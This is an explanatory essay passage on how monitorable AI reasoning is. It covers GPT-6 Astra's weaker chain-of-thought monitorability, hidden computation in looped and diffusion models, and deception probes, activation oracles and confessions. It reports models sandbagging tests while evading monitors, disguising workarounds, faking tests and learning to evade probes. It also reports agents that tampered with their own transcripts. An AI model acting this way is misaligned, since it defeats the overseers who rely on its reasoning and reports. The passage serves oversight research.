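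OpenAI has mostly kept to its policy of not grading chains of thought, and it said it still aimed to avoid this after the accidental grading it disclosed in 2026. Its models have nevertheless become harder to monitor. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's monitorability tests. At most lengths of reasoning, monitors did worse with Astra than with Sol, whether they read only the chain of thought or everything the model produced. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra.

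OpenAI attributes most of the decline in what the chain of thought reveals to shorter reasoning. Astra writes less than Sol, more often writes nothing or almost nothing, and often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Length alone can make misbehaviour harder to catch. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when the reasoning is long and 40% when it is short. It would catch 80% of misbehaviour by a model that writes long reasoning 80% of the time, but 60% by a model that does so 40% of the time, even if the two models' reasoning is equally revealing at any given length.

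In several of OpenAI's tests, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when the researchers compared long chains of thought of similar length, but not in two others, one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. In the health test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so some of the evidence missing from the reasoning was in the reply.

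A coding test showed a subtler change. The models were given tasks they could complete only by getting round a restriction. Sol tended to describe its workaround as a way to bypass the restriction, whereas Astra often presented it as an ordinary way to organise the code. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment. The monitor's threshold for flagging also explained part of the difference.

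In these tests, nobody asked the models to hide anything. In others, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Telling Astra only that someone was monitoring its reasoning didn't have this effect here, although in another test it made Astra write much less.

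A model needs little written reasoning to give a wrong answer on purpose, so OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it did need to write. The researchers chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve one secretly while working on a programming task. Sol failed almost completely at some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra could still solve them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions noticed every time.

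OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning within ordinary-looking text. This is good evidence for the central part of Pachocki's argument, because the reasoning that Astra needed to write remained visible even when Astra tried to hide it. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is easy to recognise in a programming task. The written part of a harmful plan could look innocent, like a timetable or a list of files.

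The tests may also become less reliable. In the coding test, the monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable than when it asked Astra to be more monitorable. A deceptive model could therefore affect the measurements its developers use to decide whether they can trust its reasoning. However, Sol's results hardly changed between the two requests, and Astra seemed unable to become more monitorable than usual when asked.

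### Solving problems without writing

The policy protects only what a model writes, so its value depends on how much the model can do without writing. UK AISI measures this with math problems, rating each by how long it would take a strong competition student. A model's time horizon is the rating at which it solves half of the problems without written steps. A model with a ten-minute horizon may still answer within seconds, because the ten minutes refers to the student's time.

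UK AISI gave OpenAI an estimate for Astra's system card in September and published further results in December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the December results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate that other researchers made using a broader set of tasks.

| Estimate | Astra without written steps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, September 2026 | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol |
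| UK AISI, December 2026 | About 40 minutes | At most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier |
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* | Probably 15–40 minutes | An earlier forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 |

Astra's horizon is more than eight times Sol's in the September figures. UK AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training data. The separate estimate also used other tasks, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole increase. But Astra solved nearly all of those tasks, so its limit is hard to locate. The researchers' full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour, and even 8 minutes is above their forecast for 2028. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that require several dependent steps, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups. Overseers had counted on models needing to write out their reasoning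 for these tasks.

A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning. UK AISI's December tests also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out a named topic when asked, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 adds that this finding applies only to models given explicit instructions, and that UK AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In September, UK AISI had declined to draw a conclusion about Astra's overall monitorability because it hadn't tested whether Astra evades monitors.

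*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor and colleagues), the report behind the December results, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The institute had predicted in May that they would weaken. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It calls the chain of thought the most informative source for monitoring at present, but argues that oversight relies on features that today's models merely happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text, and that developers could lose these features as they scale up training.

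### What makes models harder to read

OpenAI tried to separate some of the causes in a November 2026 study of how models acquire the abilities to reason without a chain of thought and to control the chain of thought they write. Pachocki and colleagues used the strength of each ability as an indirect measure of monitorability. They found that pre-training and architecture affected the first ability, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect because a model may have either ability without using it to avoid a monitor.

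The effect of pre-training shows up in a model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, if *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ )

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity also tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning.

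A plausible explanation is that people leave steps out when they write. A textbook may go straight from a problem to its answer, and a network can predict that answer reliably only by working it out internally. If so, developers who try to make a base model better at predicting text also train it to do more reasoning that no monitor can read, whether or not they later grade the reasoning it writes down.

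OpenAI's staff think Astra is less monitorable mainly because it is more capable. They say direct pressure on the chain of thought did not cause the decline, and changes to the architecture had little effect. The architecture is in dispute because Astra reportedly uses a limited amount of recurrent depth, which lets a network do more processing before it writes each token. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the argument divided people who had issued a warning together. Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher alarmed by the reports about Astra, both co-wrote the 2025 paper that urged developers to track and report monitorability.

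The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the decline, but doubts that it explains all of it. He would have expected a model as capable as Astra to have a time horizon of perhaps five to nine minutes without written steps, but UK AISI measured about 30. He also notes that reinforcement learning seemed to reduce models' control over their reasoning in OpenAI's March study but increased it during Astra's training, and that monitorability fell most in tests where a model's reasoning might count against it. He suggests that the architecture, the training data or accidental pressure on the reasoning may have contributed.

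Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A trend based on a few models can't show precisely where the next model should fall, and a model may improve suddenly once it can connect several steps internally. Differences in reasoning length also account for much of the decline in several tests that Mowshowitz finds suspicious. But he could reply that the shorter reasoning itself needs explaining, especially if Astra shortens it most when misbehaving.

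Comparisons between companies give him better support. According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, and even weaker Gemini models generally do better at this than OpenAI's. If control depended mainly on capability, the strongest models should have the most control, so something in how each company trains its models must also matter. OpenAI's own November study also supports this, since developers choose how much reinforcement learning to use and whether to train on other models' text.

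But Cheng's comparison is about how well models control their written reasoning, and capability better explains the ability to reason without writing. OpenAI could be largely right that Astra needs to write less because it is more capable, and Mowshowitz could still be right that capability doesn't explain how well Astra controls what it does write.

What developers can do about the decline depends on its cause. If a training choice or a mistake caused much of it, they could reverse it in the next model. If greater capability caused it, every improvement in their models will make the reasoning less useful, even if nobody grades it. Mowshowitz therefore regards OpenAI's explanation, greater capability, as the worst case and thinks OpenAI should hope it is wrong.

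### What developers propose

Pachocki doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. He hopes OpenAI can make reasoning easier to monitor once it better understands how its training objectives interact with each other and with the different ways a model can use computation when answering. He also wants to train monitors with access to the network's activations as well as its text. OpenAI already uses activations in its internal monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that begins with automated checks on activations, followed by an AI reviewer, further automated investigation and a human response.

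Another approach is to train models to be more forthcoming, for example to confess to misbehaviour when asked. Many experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought such training could become a central part of oversight as models depend less on written reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues describe most of this work as early-stage, and experts disagree about whether models trained this way would be equally honest in real use.

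Developers can also treat readability as a requirement when they design a model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they use monitorability scores to choose between algorithms, data and architectures. A company might then reject a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. If it does this alone, it may fall behind its competitors, so it would help if each company could see how much capability the others were giving up.

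*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much reading the chain of thought helps. The researchers found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to what the finished models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

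Under the disclosure proposal, developers would also give outside researchers access to the reasoning itself, which is harder to reconcile with the case for keeping it hidden. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought because public scrutiny could push companies to clean them up. But outsiders who see only summaries depend on the company to provide them, and up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing during UK AISI's long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Giving auditors private access would avoid most of the public pressure, but the developer would also have to avoid training the model to satisfy the auditors.

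OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for that limit. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress, and believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

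## Can oversight reach reasoning that is never written down?

If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, overseers will need evidence from inside the network. The network's design partly determines how hard that evidence is to get, because some designs allow much more unwritten computation than others.

### More computation without more text

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and can pass results from the last layer back to the first only by writing a token, which carries very little information. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, choosing one conveys at most about 18 bits (log₂ 200,000). The activations behind that choice might be 5,000 numbers, which take up 80,000 bits at 16 bits each. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that this loss of information gives developers a reason to let models pass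 activations forward instead of words. But models learn to reason in natural language during pre-training, and moving them away from it would probably take a lot of further training.

Recurrent depth is a more modest change, in which the model runs layers more than once before it writes a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, has 22 layers and runs them twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers would, but half the memory for weights. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) repeats a block of four layers between two opening and two closing layers, and whoever runs it chooses the number of repetitions. With 64 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers, although the model stores only eight. More repetitions improved results in school arithmetic and programming, but results on a common-sense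 test stopped improving after about eight repetitions.

Models like these, often called looped transformers, can still write a chain of thought. They may just need it less.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique called recurrent depth had improved the model but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, the company disputes the report and says it did not intend Astra to write less of its reasoning. But Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI seems to dispute the alleged effect more than the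 claim that Astra uses recurrence.

Pachocki gave one figure in reply, which was that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why this is reassuring. GPT-4, released in 2023, couldn't get far in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does entirely in activations.)

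The figure also suggests that depth alone doesn't explain how much Astra can do without writing, since UK AISI's estimate of that ability was more than eight times higher for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. This inference is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't said how deep Sol is, and ability need not rise in proportion to depth. A few more layers might let a model finish a chain of steps that it couldn't finish before.

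OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the company, makes the same claim about the whole decline in monitorability, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor*. Outsiders can't check either claim without knowing the architecture. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher quoted in the same post, complains that recurrence has made it harder for outsiders to know whether OpenAI is being safe.

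The strongest reactions came before Pachocki gave his figure. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", while noting that the amount of recurrence seemed limited. He had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Those agents had also tampered with their own transcripts. He argued that if they had been able to reason at length without writing, they could have built a false record that would have been much harder to expose. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first called the report very bad if true, then called the figure great news because the increase in depth was minor.

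Most of the remaining worry is about later models. Several experts told Kahn they feared that OpenAI would normalize the technique, and that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Korbak agrees about where that would lead. He wrote that the day a leading developer trains an unmonitorable recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, and that he would like developers to commit to never doing so. He and the critics disagree about whether a company can safely take a small step in that direction. A limit on depth would at least be easy to audit, because an inspector could calculate the depth from the design, whereas a model might behave differently when its monitorability is being tested.

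### What DiffusionGemma does between drafts

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in 2026, allows more unwritten computation in another way. It doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times. After each pass it keeps the tokens it is surest of and replaces the others with new random ones. It also carries forward a vector, or list of numbers, for every position *i* on the canvas:

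*s*ᵢ = Σᵥ *p*ᵢ(*v*) *e*(*v*)

Here *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability the model gives to token *v* at that position, and *e*(*v*) is the list of numbers that represents *v* inside the network. The vector therefore blends the representations of every token that has some probability there, and nobody can read it directly.

To measure how much this could hide, Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computation that never passes through anything people can read. The bound was 21,235 steps for Gemma 4, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based. For DiffusionGemma, it was 608,016 steps (28.6 times as many) if people can't read the blends, and 23,571 (1.1 times as many) if they can.

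To find out which figure applies, the researchers removed from each blend the information about any token with a probability below 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it hadn't needed that information. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 real user prompts. Even after the first pass, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position, so the blends mostly held guesses about the final text.

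On OpenAI's published tests, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder. But its reasoning in these tests ran over many canvases, and it completes each canvas before starting the next. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what reasoning could stay hidden within a single canvas.

The researchers found one case where the final text omitted a necessary step in the model's reasoning. They asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful attempts, the model often wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who had saved the intermediate drafts could still see the 3, but reading every draft would require far more resources for monitoring.

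Engels and colleagues warn against assuming that other designs will be as readable as DiffusionGemma. Its blends are made of word representations, which tends to make them understandable to people, though heavy training on outcomes might weaken that tendency. The activations that a looped transformer carries from one round to the next need not resemble words at all.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build a simple one, researchers collect the activations *a* behind many honest and deceptive answers. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

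P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, since the network has already produced the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained the probes on simple material, such as answers the model gave after being told to be honest or to deceive, and tested them on more realistic deception, including cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

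Deception may be so rare that most of the probe's flags would be false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe would flag about ten honest responses for every deceptive one it caught. It is therefore more useful as a low-compute first check than as a reason to act.

A probe also learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be deception itself. It might respond to the idea of deceiving someone, and so flag the honest coding agent when the agent considers faking its tests, even though the agent then fixes the software.

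### Turning activations into words

A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance. Other methods describe a model's internal states in words. Engels and colleagues name two that may become necessary if future models' internal states are harder to read than DiffusionGemma's.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had been trained further to have particular knowledge or harmful tendencies. The oracles could recover this information even when it did not appear in the text the models were processing. On each of four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that examine a network's internals, and on three they beat every other method tested.

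Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe a model's activations without needing a question about them. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't require correct descriptions as examples.

Both methods express activations as text, so researchers still have to decide whether to trust the text. An oracle can give a fluent answer that the activations don't support. A description can help the second model reconstruct an activation while misleading a person, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the words are true in their ordinary sense. Researchers can check for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the description and the model's behaviour change together.

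### Confessions

Developers can also train the model to report on itself. Pachocki gives these reports, called confessions, as an example of a monitor with direct access to the network's internals. Although a confession is itself text, the network that writes it also did the task, so it can draw on activations left over from that work that aren't available to an outside reader of the transcript.

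Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, it is asked to report whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A coding agent that fakes its tests therefore keeps any reward it got by faking them, and gets more for admitting it. The method relies on an admission being easier to produce than a lie the judge can't detect.

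The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. Because these include cases in which the model behaved well, the share of its misbehaviour that it concealed was higher. For example, a model that misbehaves 8% of the time and fails to confess half of it would score 4%. The model often confessed, but training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

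A model also can't confess what it has no access to. In the thyroid study, the patient's sex influenced the model's diagnoses even though its reasoning didn't treat sex as relevant, and the model might sincerely deny that influence.

### Training against the readings

A developer could lower a model's reward whenever a probe detects deception. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues tested this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), using programming tasks where models learned to cheat by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. Some models became honest. Others kept cheating, but their activations no longer triggered the probe. Still others added a justification for the cheat, and the probe then classified the response as honest.

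The activations changed in this way even in models that received no penalty. Reinforcement learning altered the models' representations, so a probe fitted before training was unreliable by the end. The penalty itself encouraged the justifications, because the policy gradient multiplies the reward by changes in the probability of tokens. The penalty therefore makes some texts less likely than others, but it doesn't directly push the model to write the same text with different activations. These justifications resemble the motivated reasoning that Pachocki worries about in chains of thought.

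So the problem seen with text does recur, but models became honest when training combined a large penalty with a strong constraint that kept them close to their original behaviour. A developer has to choose the strength of both, and on most tasks she can't check whether she has chosen well.

*Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports a more discouraging result about what models could learn. Models deliberately trained to evade probes for harmless concepts also evaded deception probes they had never encountered. Models without such training have shown little control over scores computed from their activations. Developers would have to create this ability, but they might do so by accident. Even if a developer never puts a probe in the reward, retraining until the probe stops flagging the model selects for models that don't set it off.

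### Inspecting a mechanism or judging conduct

Unwritten computation mostly fails the tests for action. In an ordinary transformer, nothing can stop it partway through a pass, and most of it is probably what Peacocke calls mental activity. The case is less clear for newer designs. Some looped transformers have a small trained component that estimates after each round whether a token needs another round. DiffusionGemma also stops revising early once its guesses have settled, and it can correct itself before then. When it was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told to answer before giving its reasoning, it first favoured 9, then changed to 8 as the reasoning further along in the text took shape.

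But stopping is weak evidence of guidance, since an electric kettle also switches itself off when the water boils. The correction from 9 to 8 is better evidence, because guidance involves correcting mistakes. The correction would count as guidance in Peacocke's sense only if something in the network represented the aim and kept the computation directed at it, which the study didn't test.

An overseer therefore can't assume that a reading from inside the network shows something the model did. Yet this unwritten computation may matter most for safety, because a model can misbehave there without leaving evidence in its text. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly at safety research. Its actions alone might look exactly like honest mistakes.

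For most unwritten computation, inspecting a machine is a better model of oversight than judging an agent's actions. An engineer who finds the pressure in a boiler too high shuts it down, looks for the cause and asks who was supposed to be monitoring it. A developer can respond to a worrying probe reading in the same way, by holding back the output and finding out what in the training produced the reading. The developer doesn't need to decide whether the network acts in order to do this. Training against the probe is dangerous because, like adjusting a boiler's gauge, it can change the reading without fixing the underlying problem.

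The comparison is limited because pressure is a physical quantity, while a deception probe gets its meaning from examples that people have judged to be deceptive. An inspector who uses the probe is therefore already relying on somebody's judgement of conduct. Confessions are even less like gauge readings, because asking a model to account for what it did treats it as answerable, in Hieronymi's sense, for questions it has settled. A developer can use the answers without deciding whether the model really is answerable, provided she tests how often they are right, as she would with a probe.

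Overseers can also inspect a model's activations to help judge its conduct. Suppose the coding agent edits the test file without writing down a decision to do so. Its activations just before the command may be the only evidence of whether it was correcting a bad test or faking a pass. An overseer who uses this evidence is still judging the edit, just as a court that relies on a blood test is judging how someone drove.
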